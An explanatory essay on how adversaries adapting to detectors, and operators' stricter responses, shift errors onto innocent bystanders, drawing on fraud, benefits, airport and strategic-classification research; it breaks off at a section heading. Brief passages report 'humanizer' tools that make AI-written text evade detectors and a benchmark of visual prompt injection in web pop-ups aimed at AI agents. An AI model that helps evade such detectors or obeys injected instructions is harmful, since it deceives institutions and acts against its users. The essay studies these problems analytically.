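# When Adversaries Adapt to AI Classifiers and Shift the Costs onto Bystanders

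## How a detector's errors can move onto bystanders

Email providers, banks, benefit offices, police forces and armies use automatic detectors to decide which people, messages, payments or places deserve suspicion. A detector may be a classifier that learns from past cases or a rule that someone wrote by hand. Either kind gives its targets a reason to change what they do. A spammer rewords a message, a fraudster applies under another name, or a thief tries the next town. Whoever runs the detector tends to notice eventually and respond by choosing a stricter setting, widening a rule or requiring another form. These changes also apply to people the detector was never meant to catch, and each round of adaptation and response can leave them worse off or no worse off than before. Determining which happened takes some simple arithmetic and more data than most organisations release.

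A university that checks essays for machine-written text faces this problem on a small scale. The operator is the university, which deploys the detector and sets the threshold for suspicion. The adversary is a student who submits an essay written by a language model, perhaps after running it through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text so that detectors miss it. A bystander is a student who wrote her own essay. The software may still flag it, and then she has to show that the work is hers.

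### Measuring the errors

Most detectors give each case a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more adversaries, but also more bystanders.

Four quantities describe how well this works. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly adversarial. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of adversarial cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly adversarial. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent cases are flagged, but the false positive rate is a share of all innocent cases, while precision is a share of all flagged cases.

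Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are rightly flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are wrongly flagged. When adversaries are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to one, so wrong flags can far outnumber right ones even if f is small. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Real base rates can be very low. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks.

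### One million accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are malicious, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 malicious accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent ones. Its precision is therefore 47.6%, which means slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent.

The adversaries then adapt, and the detection rate falls to 50%. The operator lowers the threshold until the detection rate is back at 90%. Suppose this raises the false positive rate to 5%.

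| Stage | Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| Adversaries adapt | 50% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 33.6% |
| Operator lowers the threshold | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |

Precision drops by 14 percentage points between the first row and the second, but the detector flags no more innocent people than before. They make up a larger share of those flagged only because the detector now misses more of the guilty. A bystander's chance of being wrongly flagged is still one in a hundred. In the third row, that chance rises to one in twenty. The detector catches 4,000 more malicious accounts than in the second row but wrongly flags 39,600 more innocent people, or roughly ten for each additional malicious account.

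A fall in precision alone therefore doesn't show that bystanders are worse off, though it does give staff who act on the flags reason to trust each one less. The false positive rate or the number of wrong flags is a better measure of harm to bystanders, and in this example both change only when the operator makes a change.

The step from the first row to the second has a measured counterpart in the essay example. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran two commercial detectors on 642 published abstracts and on versions that a language model had rewritten or composed afresh. With the threshold at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector Pangram missed 13.5% of the model's versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. After a humanizer had reworked them, it missed 96.6%. A humanizer does nothing to an honest writer's text, so at a fixed threshold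 her score stays put. On untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern language models, Pangram raised no flags at all. (It flagged 14.9% of untouched recent abstracts, but some of their authors may have had a model's help, so those are not confirmed errors.)

When cheaters evade a detector, the text it still flags can include writing that a model polished. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the recent abstracts that a model had only been asked to improve. If a university allows this kind of polishing, the people who do it are bystanders, and they run a higher risk of being flagged than a student who cheats and then covers it up.

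The university also could not easily restore the lost detection by lowering the threshold. The humanized texts had average Pangram scores of 0.03 to 0.04, so the threshold would have to be near the bottom of the scale. Karr and colleagues tested only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so it is unknown how many honest writers such a low threshold would falsely flag.

The worked example assumes a jump from 1% to 5%, but the actual increase depends on how closely the adapted adversaries resemble innocent people, and it can be far larger. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a detector that protects AI agents from malicious instructions in web pop-ups. Retraining the detector on the attacks that had beaten it cut their success rate from 91.5% to zero, but false alarms on harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% in one setting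 and to 76.7% in another.

### Why the operator might not lower the threshold

The third row does not have to follow the second. An operator that weighs the harm from both kinds of error will flag a case when the probability that it is adversarial exceeds A / (A + M), where A is the harm from accusing an innocent person and M is the harm from missing an adversary. If the two are equal, the operator should flag anything above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful, it should flag anything above 10%. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys that expose disloyal insiders, also finds that the preferred threshold depends on how these two harms compare. An operator can underestimate A because part of that harm falls on the person accused. A bank that refuses an honest customer's payment might lose a fee and some goodwill, while the customer may be stranded at a petrol station.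 If the operator counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold lower than it would if it counted the customer's as well.

Many operators respond to false alarms by loosening the detector. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, when a rule fires too often, security analysts commonly add exceptions for the legitimate software that triggers it. This spares bystanders but may let attackers through, since they can meet some of these exceptions just by giving a file the right name. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a similar choice in January 2025, saying the company's content filters would require much higher confidence before removing a post. He called this a tradeoff, in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but fewer innocent posts would come down.

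### How the costs travel

Lowering a detector's threshold is the most direct way to shift its errors onto bystanders. Where the detector has no score to adjust, a wider rule has the same effect. For example, an operator that used to block one internet address may block the whole range around it. Which bystanders are caught depends a good deal on imitation, the adversary's effort to look like innocent people, because the people adversaries copy become the hardest to tell apart from them.

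Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learned detector to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and refers the riskiest to staff. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), acknowledges that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may share traits with legitimate requests from a particular group. In the year to March 2025, the model referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, although staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. For some older age groups, it referred requests more often and was right less often. The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises British public spending, describes older claimants and foreign nationals as "over referred" and adds that they were more likely to have to find extra evidence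 for their claims. Fraudsters imitating these groups could produce this pattern, but so could a model that fits the groups badly, and one year's figures are not enough to tell which is the cause.

An operator can also put everyone through an extra check instead of trying to pick people out. Nobody is then wrongly accused, so the false positive rate doesn't measure the burden of the check. Theorists use the term social burden for the expected time, effort or money that people who deserve a favourable result must spend to get it. This may be trivial for each person but enormous in total. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, estimated that one version, Google's reCAPTCHAv2, had taken up 819 million hours of human time over at least 512 billion sessions, or under six seconds a session.

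A better measurement comes from airports. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress required airports to screen every checked bag, and airports began doing so on different dates. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, found that baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. They also made a rough estimate that more than 100 people died on the roads because travellers drove to avoid the inconvenience. The fall in passengers is much better supported, because passengers changing planes, who did not go through the screening again, showed no such fall on the same flights.

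An adversary can also use a bystander as cover by acting through their identity, device, address or presence. For example, someone takes over a stranger's email account and sends spam from it. The provider's filter correctly identifies the spam and shuts the account, and the owner, who didn't send it, loses years of correspondence. The provider may well record the case as a success, so this kind of harm to bystanders can grow without changing the false positive rate. The more a detector trusts accounts with a long, clean history, the more reason thieves have to steal them.

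The remaining route is displacement, in which adversaries move to other victims, places or channels with weaker protection. The bystanders are harmed by the original crime rather than by a detector flagging them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured displacement caused by Lojack, a concealed radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Lojack recovers cars rather than flagging suspects, but the same reasoning applies to detectors. Ford fitted it to certain models in four Mexican states and advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the scheme rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction had moved elsewhere. That share is modest, but it raised the risk of theft for owners of those models in states without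 the scheme by 52%, and by 156% in the nearest states.

Displacement can also cancel the whole gain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of crime-prevention research, summarises a 2006 review of five studies of airport metal detectors and passenger screening. The measures were associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking. The combined effect was not statistically significant. The data end in 1996, so they don't cover airport security since 2001.

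### Deterrence, which works the other way

A detector can also lead adversaries to give up, which benefits everyone, including people who never come near it. Lojack is again an example. In the United States it carried no outward sign, so any car might have had one. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a digest of work by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, reports that after the device arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things changed in those cities too, so one can't safely credit Lojack with the full declines. But the contrast with Mexico makes sense. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes it to visibility, since thieves who can see which cars are protected steal the others, and otherwise they have to worry about every car.

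Deterrence can lower a detector's precision, so an outsider who sees only that figure can badly misjudge the outcome. If half of the malicious accounts in the million-account example leave for good and the detector doesn't change, it makes 4,500 right flags and the same 9,900 wrong ones. Precision falls to 31.3%, lower than after the adversaries' successful evasion, even though the platform has half as many attackers and no bystander is worse off.

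Operators often claim deterrence, which is hard to check. DWP told Parliament that its model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by rejecting about 7,000 requests, while its controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports official estimates of yearly fraud on advances of £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. Some deterrence is plausible, but these figures cannot show how large it was, because the ranges overlap and several controls were running at once.

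### What would show a shift

Someone who says that a fraud detector now hurts honest customers because fraudsters have adapted to it is making three claims: fraudsters changed their behaviour in response to the detector, the operator responded to that change, and harm to honest customers rose as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the earlier ones can be true even if the later ones are false.

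The best evidence of harm is the false positive rate before and after the operator's response, with innocence defined the same way both times. Measuring it requires finding out the truth about a random sample of cases, including ones the detector didn't flag. Extra checks, cover and displacement need to be measured separately, by counting hours lost, accounts shut and crimes against people outside the detector's reach. DWP does part of this by mixing randomly chosen requests with the model's referrals without telling its staff which are which. Its headline result is that the model is "around 3 times more effective" than random selection, but that ratio doesn't show what share of the people referred are innocent. If staff reject 2% of random requests, they reject 6% of the model's referrals, and 94 of every 100 people it refers had done nothing wrong. If they reject 20% of random requests,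 the figure is 40 of every 100.

To prove adaptation, researchers should show that adversaries are doing something new because of the detector. A drop in the detection rate at an unchanged threshold is good evidence, as is a change in tactics soon after a new rule. A drop in the number of flags is not enough, because both evasion and deterrence can cause it.

Measuring the harm also requires a comparison group of people whom the operator's response did not affect, to rule out other causes. The connecting passengers in Blalock and colleagues' study are close to ideal. But displacement makes such groups unreliable. If thieves move from protected states to unprotected ones, theft in the unprotected states is higher than it would have been without the scheme, and a simple comparison exaggerates the benefit. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own past, then checked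 the result against states too far away to attract the displaced thieves.

Operators seldom publish the figures that would show whether a detector's errors have moved onto bystanders, usually because they say disclosure helps the adversary. DWP withholds 17 fields from the public record of its model, saying the details could hamper crime prevention. The ICO (2024), Britain's freedom-of-information regulator, upheld the same exemption when a member of the public asked about the department's anti-fraud models. The argument is strong for a list of the model's inputs but much weaker for an error rate, which reveals little about how to avoid a flag.

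Cost and reputation also play a part. Counting the adversaries a detector missed means examining many ordinary cases to find a few bad ones. Max Davy, who used to work as a data scientist in this field, writes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that large platforms have such estimates but publish counts of removals and appeals instead. He gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Wrongful removals therefore probably rose, but since many people never appeal, nobody outside the company can say by how much.

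The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the literal reading, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare, and they argue for precision and recall instead. The example of the million accounts supports their argument, because a detector that flags nobody would be 99% accurate by the literal measure, while the detector in the example is 98.9% accurate before the adversaries adapt.

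## What strategic classification says about the cost to honest people

In the example of the million accounts, the rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5% was an assumption. In strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features at a cost to get a better result, researchers try to derive such a rise from what each side wants. The best-known result on this question is that when an operator gains accuracy by anticipating gaming, people who deserved to pass face a higher cost of passing. The proof is short, but its assumptions fit a loan application better than a spam filter. Everyone in the model can respond to the rule, so it contains no bystanders. A different model, in which attackers hide among people going about their ordinary business, does contain bystanders, and its outcome depends on how heavily the operator weighs false alarms.

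### A published rule and people who respond to it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the operator, moves first by publishing a rule. Contestant, a person who wants a favourable result, reads the rule and may, at a cost both players know, change her features before the operator sees them. The operator then applies the rule and scores itself on whether the result matches what she deserved before she changed anything.

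"Strategic Classification" opens with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school might want to use it to decide whom to admit. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a parent finds the cheapest change that would get her child in, and makes it if it costs less than the place is worth to her. A school that knows this can require more books than it would if nobody gamed the rule.

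Hardt and colleagues prove that if each state has a price and moving between states costs the difference, as with buying 50 more books, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with assumed costs for each change a spammer might make. Removing a link to malware, for example, has a high cost because the link was the reason for the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. Most later methods handle only rules that add up weighted features, but *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) extends the approach to more flexible models such as neural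 networks. It too measures success by accuracy after gaming.

In strategic classification, a "positive" is the favourable result that a person wants and may deserve, such as a loan or a university place, whereas in fraud detection it is a flag. A deserving applicant whom the operator refuses is therefore a false negative in this literature, but a fraud team would call the same error a false positive. Scores in strategic classification measure how deserving someone looks, so an operator becomes stricter by raising the threshold, while an operator using a suspicion score becomes stricter by lowering it.

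### Why anticipating gaming costs deserving people more

Hardt and colleagues counted only the operator's accuracy. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, asked what the operator's caution does to everyone else. Their measure is social burden, which averages the cost of the cheapest successful change over everyone deserving:

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that the rule accepts | deserving ]

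Here x is a person's present features, x′ is what she might change them to, and c is the cost of the change. Someone who already passes contributes zero, while someone for whom passing would cost more than it is worth contributes that full cost, even though she would sensibly give up.

The theorem needs one assumption about costs. Let ℓ be the likelihood that a person with given features is deserving. Costs are "outcome-monotonic" if changing one's features to lower ℓ is free, while changing them to raise ℓ has a cost that grows with the size of the increase. Milli and colleagues' intuition is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt. The proof has four steps if a favourable result is worth 1 to everybody.

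1. Every rule acts like a threshold on ℓ. Of all the features that the rule accepts, take those with the lowest likelihood, and call that likelihood τ. Anyone above τ can move there for free, and anyone below it pays least by climbing to τ and no further.
2. If nobody could change their features, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, because the operator should accept people who are more likely than not to be deserving.
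3. When people can change their features, a threshold of 0.5 already admits everyone at or above 0.5, plus some people below it who can afford the climb. A lower threshold would only admit more people who are probably undeserving. So any threshold that is more accurate than 0.5 must be higher than 0.5.
4. Raising the threshold never makes it cheaper for anyone to reach. If accuracy has changed, some people who could afford the old threshold cannot afford the new one, so their cost has risen. Every likelihood is above zero, so some of these people are deserving, and the average cost to deserving people has gone up.

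Any accuracy gained over the 0.5 threshold therefore comes with a higher social burden, though the theorem does not establish the size of the increase, which could be tiny. The increase comes from the operator's response to gaming. If other people game a rule that stays fixed, it becomes no harder for a deserving person to pass, just as evasion alone left the false positive rate at 1% in the million-account example.

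### A worked example

Suppose likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a favourable result is worth 1, and each 0.2 of improvement costs 1. Everyone up to 0.2 below the threshold then moves up to it, and everyone further below stays where they are. With a threshold of τ, the operator therefore accepts everyone whose original likelihood was at least a = τ − 0.2.

Accepting a person with likelihood ℓ is correct with probability ℓ, and refusing her is correct with probability 1 − ℓ. Averaged over everyone, accuracy is 0.5 + a − a². A person below the threshold needs 5(τ − ℓ) to reach it. The social burden is 5τ³/3, the average of this amount over deserving people, whose number rises in proportion to ℓ.

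| Threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Deserving people refused | Undeserving people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 9% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 16% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 36% | 16% |

An operator that ignores gaming picks a threshold of 0.5, and one that fully anticipates it picks 0.7. The higher threshold raises accuracy by four percentage points but nearly triples the social burden. The share of deserving people the operator refuses, which a fraud team would call its false positive rate, rises from 9% to 25%.

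At a threshold of 0.7, the operator accepts exactly the people who started at 0.5 or above, the same people it would have accepted if gaming were impossible. This restores all the accuracy it had lost, but people who started between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to 0.7 to be accepted. Without gaming, they would have been accepted as they were, and three in five of them deserve to be accepted.

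How bad this looks depends on what one counts. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make, not the effort they would have needed but didn't make. In the example, that figure rises only from 0.07 to 0.11 per deserving person. Most of the social burden at 0.7 belongs to deserving people who are too far below the threshold to try. They lose the favourable result instead, and counting that loss as zero seems wrong, so neither measure is obviously right.

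The operator could stop at a threshold of 0.6, which gets three quarters of the accuracy gain of 0.7 with about two fifths of the added burden. Milli and colleagues suggest a middle threshold for an aid organisation after a disaster, because people in need may find it very hard to change how they look on paper, while false claims use up aid that others need. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually when knowledge of how to game it spreads slowly. Their example is a group of self-published romance authors who used private chats to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

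An operator might also have a strategic reason to set the threshold below 0.7. Choosing 0.7 assumes that the operator commits to a rule and people then adjust to it. If both sides instead settle where neither wants to change, given what the other is doing (a Nash equilibrium), the threshold can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 in this example. At 0.6, the people who have moved up to the threshold started between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of them are deserving, so the operator gains nothing by turning them away.

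Secrecy can also affect the social burden, and operators such as DWP withhold details of their models. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study an operator that discloses a range of possible rules and privately picks one of them. They assume that people are cautious and only make an effort that is certain to succeed. Widening the range can never reduce the burden on such people, because they have to satisfy every rule in it. If the operator in the example announced only that its threshold lay between 0.6 and 0.8, people would have to aim for 0.8, and the burden would be 0.85 even if the real threshold were 0.7. But an operator with more freedom to be vague may choose a different rule, and Hikri and Rosenfeld argue that the burden could quite plausibly fall as a result.

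### Who pays more

The average can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to 0–100, with records of who later defaulted. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When a lender raises its threshold, creditworthy black applicants must therefore raise their scores more, on average, than creditworthy white applicants, and this gap widens as the threshold rises.

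The difference in scores comes from data, but Milli and colleagues calculated the burden by assuming that each extra point costs every borrower the same amount. They computed the gap in burden between the groups for several such amounts. They did not observe anyone gaming a score, or any lender raising its threshold in response. Whether the gap widens as the threshold rises also depends partly on their choice of measure. If one counts net benefit instead of social burden, the disadvantaged group is still never better off than the other, but the gap need not grow.

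Two groups with identical features can also bear unequal burdens if the same improvement costs one of them more. Suppose the improvement in the worked example costs a second group twice as much. That group's burden is 0.42 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.14 at 0.7, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.21 to 0.57. An operator that checks only its error rates could miss this. According to *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025), accepting the same share of deserving people in each group does not guarantee a small gap in burden. The deserving people who are refused might be just short of the threshold in one group and far below it in the other.

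*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when one group can game a classifier more easily than another, there are also errors that no single rule can remove. Suppose everyone with a true score of 0.5 or more is deserving. Members of group A can raise their score by up to 0.2 and members of group B by up to 0.1, and the same threshold applies to both. A threshold of 0.7 classifies group A correctly but rejects deserving members of group B whose true scores are between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 classifies group B correctly but accepts undeserving members of group A whose true scores are between 0.4 and 0.5. Any threshold in between makes some of both errors, and both favour group A.

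Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising group B, for example by paying for its members' test preparation, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the operator had set the threshold at 0.6 because it particularly dislikes refusing deserving people. A subsidy that halves group B's costs lets everyone climb 0.2, so the operator can raise the threshold to 0.7 and make no mistakes. Deserving people in group B who start below 0.7 must now climb further, at half the price. Those at exactly 0.5 pay the same as before, and the rest pay more, including some who used to pass for free. Deserving people in group A who start below 0.7 also pay more. Only the operator gains, and if it funds the subsidy, even that depends on how much the subsidy costs.

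A fraud check that a salaried homeowner passes with a payslip and a utility bill may take someone with casual jobs and a shared flat a day's work. A professional fraudster with a good forger may pass it easily, which would put the fraudster in group A.

### People who don't play the game

All these results assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a review of the field, notes that the vast majority of work assumes optimal responses and that most of it assumes that everyone can respond.

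Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this is a poor description of real behaviour. If people responded perfectly to a cut-off, they would bunch exactly at it and leave a gap just below. American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although many lenders used a cut-off of 620. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that other lenders may have used different cut-offs, which weakens this evidence. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though an extra half star brings in customers. A field experiment in Kenya offers more direct evidence. An app rewarded people if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, and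 those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, also found in user studies that people misjudge how much each feature matters. Such mistakes can help or hurt the operator.

An operator that expects people to game its rule perfectly will be too strict, which adds to the social burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than the result is worth, assuming perfect gaming leads the operator to choose the rule with the highest social burden. In their alternative model, people aim at a slightly wrong version of the rule, and the operator's best threshold is lower.

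Suppose that in the worked example, half the people at every level of likelihood leave their features alone, perhaps because they don't know the rule or think gaming it is cheating. The most accurate threshold is now 0.6. An operator that wrongly believes everyone games will still choose 0.7, and its accuracy will be 0.73 instead of 0.74. At that threshold it refuses 25% of deserving gamers and 49% of deserving non-gamers. If it had ignored gaming and stayed at 0.5, it would have refused 25% of deserving non-gamers, so adjusting for gaming nearly doubles the refusals among people who never gamed. These people are the closest to bystanders in this branch of the theory, and most of its models leave them out.

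### Rules that reward real improvement

Milli and colleagues' theorem assumes that every change is gaming, which leaves a person no more deserving than before. This assumption is sometimes wrong. A student who studies harder to pass an exam also learns something, and most people would not call her effort a waste.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) separates features that cause the outcome from those that only correlate with it. In its loan example, a higher income might make someone more likely to repay, while education might predict repayment only because both reflect a person's background. If the lending rule uses only causal features, people who respond to it become more likely to repay. Under certain conditions, and if people can make a large enough effort, such a rule makes no errors once they have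 responded.

The rule achieves this by being very demanding, so people still lose in the short run. Góis and colleagues prove that when an operator starts to anticipate responses, people's immediate benefit falls. The long run can be different because an undeserved success may hurt the person who gets it. A borrower who wins a home loan and then defaults can lose the house. People as a whole gain from the stricter rule if the loss from an undeserved success is greater than

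(extra spending + value of the approvals lost) / (share who now improve instead of gaming + share who no longer get an undeserved approval)

For example, suppose an approval is worth 1 and the stricter rule raises average spending by 0.03. Of the whole population, the rule rejects 2% whom the operator used to accept rightly and 8% whom it used to accept wrongly, and it leads another 10% to improve instead of gaming. The fraction is then 0.13 / 0.18, so people are better off on average only if an undeserved approval harms its recipient by more than about 0.72.

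This is a good reply to the theorem when the applicant and the operator both want the loan to work out, but it doesn't carry over well to fraud. A fraudster who plans to vanish with the money loses nothing from an undeserved approval, and more honest paperwork won't turn a stolen identity into a real one. The average also hides the losses of people who already deserved approval and now spend more to get it, with nothing in return. Góis and colleagues tested their results on simulated responses, so how often real rules meet the condition is an open question.

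### Harm from other people's gaming

In the models discussed so far, other people's gaming affects an honest person only through the operator's choice of rule. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2025) adds externalities, where one person's manipulation directly harms others. For example, the price of books goes up if every parent buys an attic full of them, and a bank's process is likely to become stricter for everyone if many loan applicants inflate their figures.

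These externalities can harm a person who changes nothing. In the formula that Hossain and colleagues give for the loan example, the harm to each applicant depends on how much both she and the other applicant have manipulated, so an honest applicant is still harmed by the other's manipulation. But every applicant in the model has the option to manipulate, and there is no separate class of people who cannot or will not adapt. Their main results also require the externality to be symmetric, meaning that both people in any pair suffer the same harm from their interaction. That is reasonable for rivals bidding up the price of books, but much less so for a fraudster and an honest claimant. The model also represents the bank's stricter process only as a reduction in the applicants' payoffs, not as a choice the bank makes, so it cannot be used to trace harm from adaptation through the operator's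 response.

### Attackers who hide among innocent people

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) analyses a game in which innocent people do not adapt. A user is an attacker with probability p and otherwise innocent. A fixed share P_N(v) of innocent people show behaviour v, such as logging in to a server a certain number of times. Attackers choose their behaviour to maximise their reward minus a loss c_d if the operator flags them. The operator gains c_d when it catches an attacker and loses c_fa for each false alarm.

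At equilibrium, both the operator and the attackers randomise, because the other side could exploit a predictable choice. If the operator always flagged anything above a fixed threshold, attackers would stay just below it, and the operator would flag only innocent people. It would then want to lower the threshold, and attackers would move down again. If attackers always did the same thing, the operator would flag exactly that. The operator therefore draws its threshold at random from a range, making behaviour that rewards attackers more also more likely to be flagged, by just enough that they gain nothing from being bolder.

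The attackers' choice follows from the operator's indifference. Let α_v be the share of attackers who choose behaviour v. If the operator flags v, its expected gain from catches is p × α_v × c_d and its expected loss from false alarms is (1 − p) × P_N(v) × c_fa. An operator that flags v only some of the time must be indifferent between flagging it and leaving it alone, so the two amounts are equal:

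p × α_v × c_d = (1 − p) × P_N(v) × c_fa

Solving for α_v gives the formula that Dritsoula and colleagues prove:

α_v = ((1 − p) / p) × (c_fa / c_d) × P_N(v)

Since everything in front of P_N(v) is constant, attackers spread themselves over these behaviours in the same proportions as innocent people do. Imitation is their best strategy here, and they copy only the ordinary behaviour that pays them best. Rearranging the same equation gives the mix of people who show behaviour v:

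innocent people / attackers = (1 − p) × P_N(v) / (p × α_v) = c_d / c_fa

Innocent people and attackers at v are equally likely to be flagged, so the ratio of innocent people to attackers is the same among those flagged as among everyone at v. Where the operator is indifferent between flagging and not flagging, this ratio equals the value it places on catching an attacker divided by the loss it assigns to a false alarm.

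This matches the earlier threshold rule, A / (A + M), with c_fa as A, the harm of a false accusation, and c_d as M, the harm of a miss. Attackers adopt each behaviour until the probability that someone showing it is guilty equals that threshold. The ratio does not depend on the base rate of attackers. With a fixed detector, precision falls as attackers become rarer, but here the operator responds by flagging less.

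Dritsoula and colleagues give an example in which one user in five is an attacker. The operator gains 120 for catching an attacker and loses 140 for a false alarm. Innocent users access a server an average of 20 times out of a possible 100, and an attacker gains 1 from each access. By their formulas, attackers imitate only the busiest innocent users, those with 23 or more accesses. The operator never flags anyone with 23 or fewer, and each access beyond that adds 1/120 to the chance of being flagged. It flags about 0.45% of innocent users and 2.1% of attackers, or six innocent users for every seven attackers. The threat of being flagged still limits each attacker's net gain to 23, compared with 100 if there were no detector.

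Suppose half of the 140 falls on the person accused, and the operator counts only its own 70. The ratio doubles to twelve innocent people for every seven attackers. The operator starts flagging at 22 accesses, and the share of innocent people it flags rises to about 0.96%. The share of attackers it flags hardly changes, at 2.2%, and an attacker's net gain falls from 23 to 21. By ignoring the harm to bystanders, the operator more than doubles the number of them it flags and improves security only slightly.

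The extra flags are also unevenly distributed. About four in five innocent people in the original example run no risk because they use the server 23 times or fewer. All the false alarms fall on heavy users, whose ordinary habits happen to resemble a profitable attack. Two heavy users who behave identically may get different results by chance. A fixed threshold is not clearly fairer, since it can lead to different results for two people whose use differs by a single access. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed thresholds inherently violate the principle of treating similar people alike.

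In a small simulation, Dritsoula and colleagues tested whether an operator could escape the trade-off by collecting more data on everyone. They added a second feature based on how many of a user's attempted connections fail. The operator did much better while attackers were unaware of the feature. Once attackers knew of it and adjusted, the operator lost most, but not all, of that gain.

The exact ratio depends on strong assumptions. Both sides know how common attackers are, how innocent people behave and what each outcome is worth to the other. They choose once and at the same time. The loss from being caught is the same for every attack, which rules out fines that rise with the amount stolen. Attackers also keep their reward even when the operator catches them. This last assumption fits a malicious app that has already copied its users' data before the app store removes it but, as Dritsoula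 and colleagues point out, it does not fit a spam filter, because a message the filter blocks earns the spammer nothing.

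## What performative prediction says about repeated retraining

In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the attackers and the operator each choose once. A real operator trains a detector, sees attackers evade it, retrains it on newer data, and may repeat this for years. Researchers in performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are later judged on, have shown that this process settles if the data change little enough in response to each new model. When attackers stay just under a threshold, retraining may cycle without settling. Even if it does settle, the resulting model can be a bad one.

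### Stable models and optimal models

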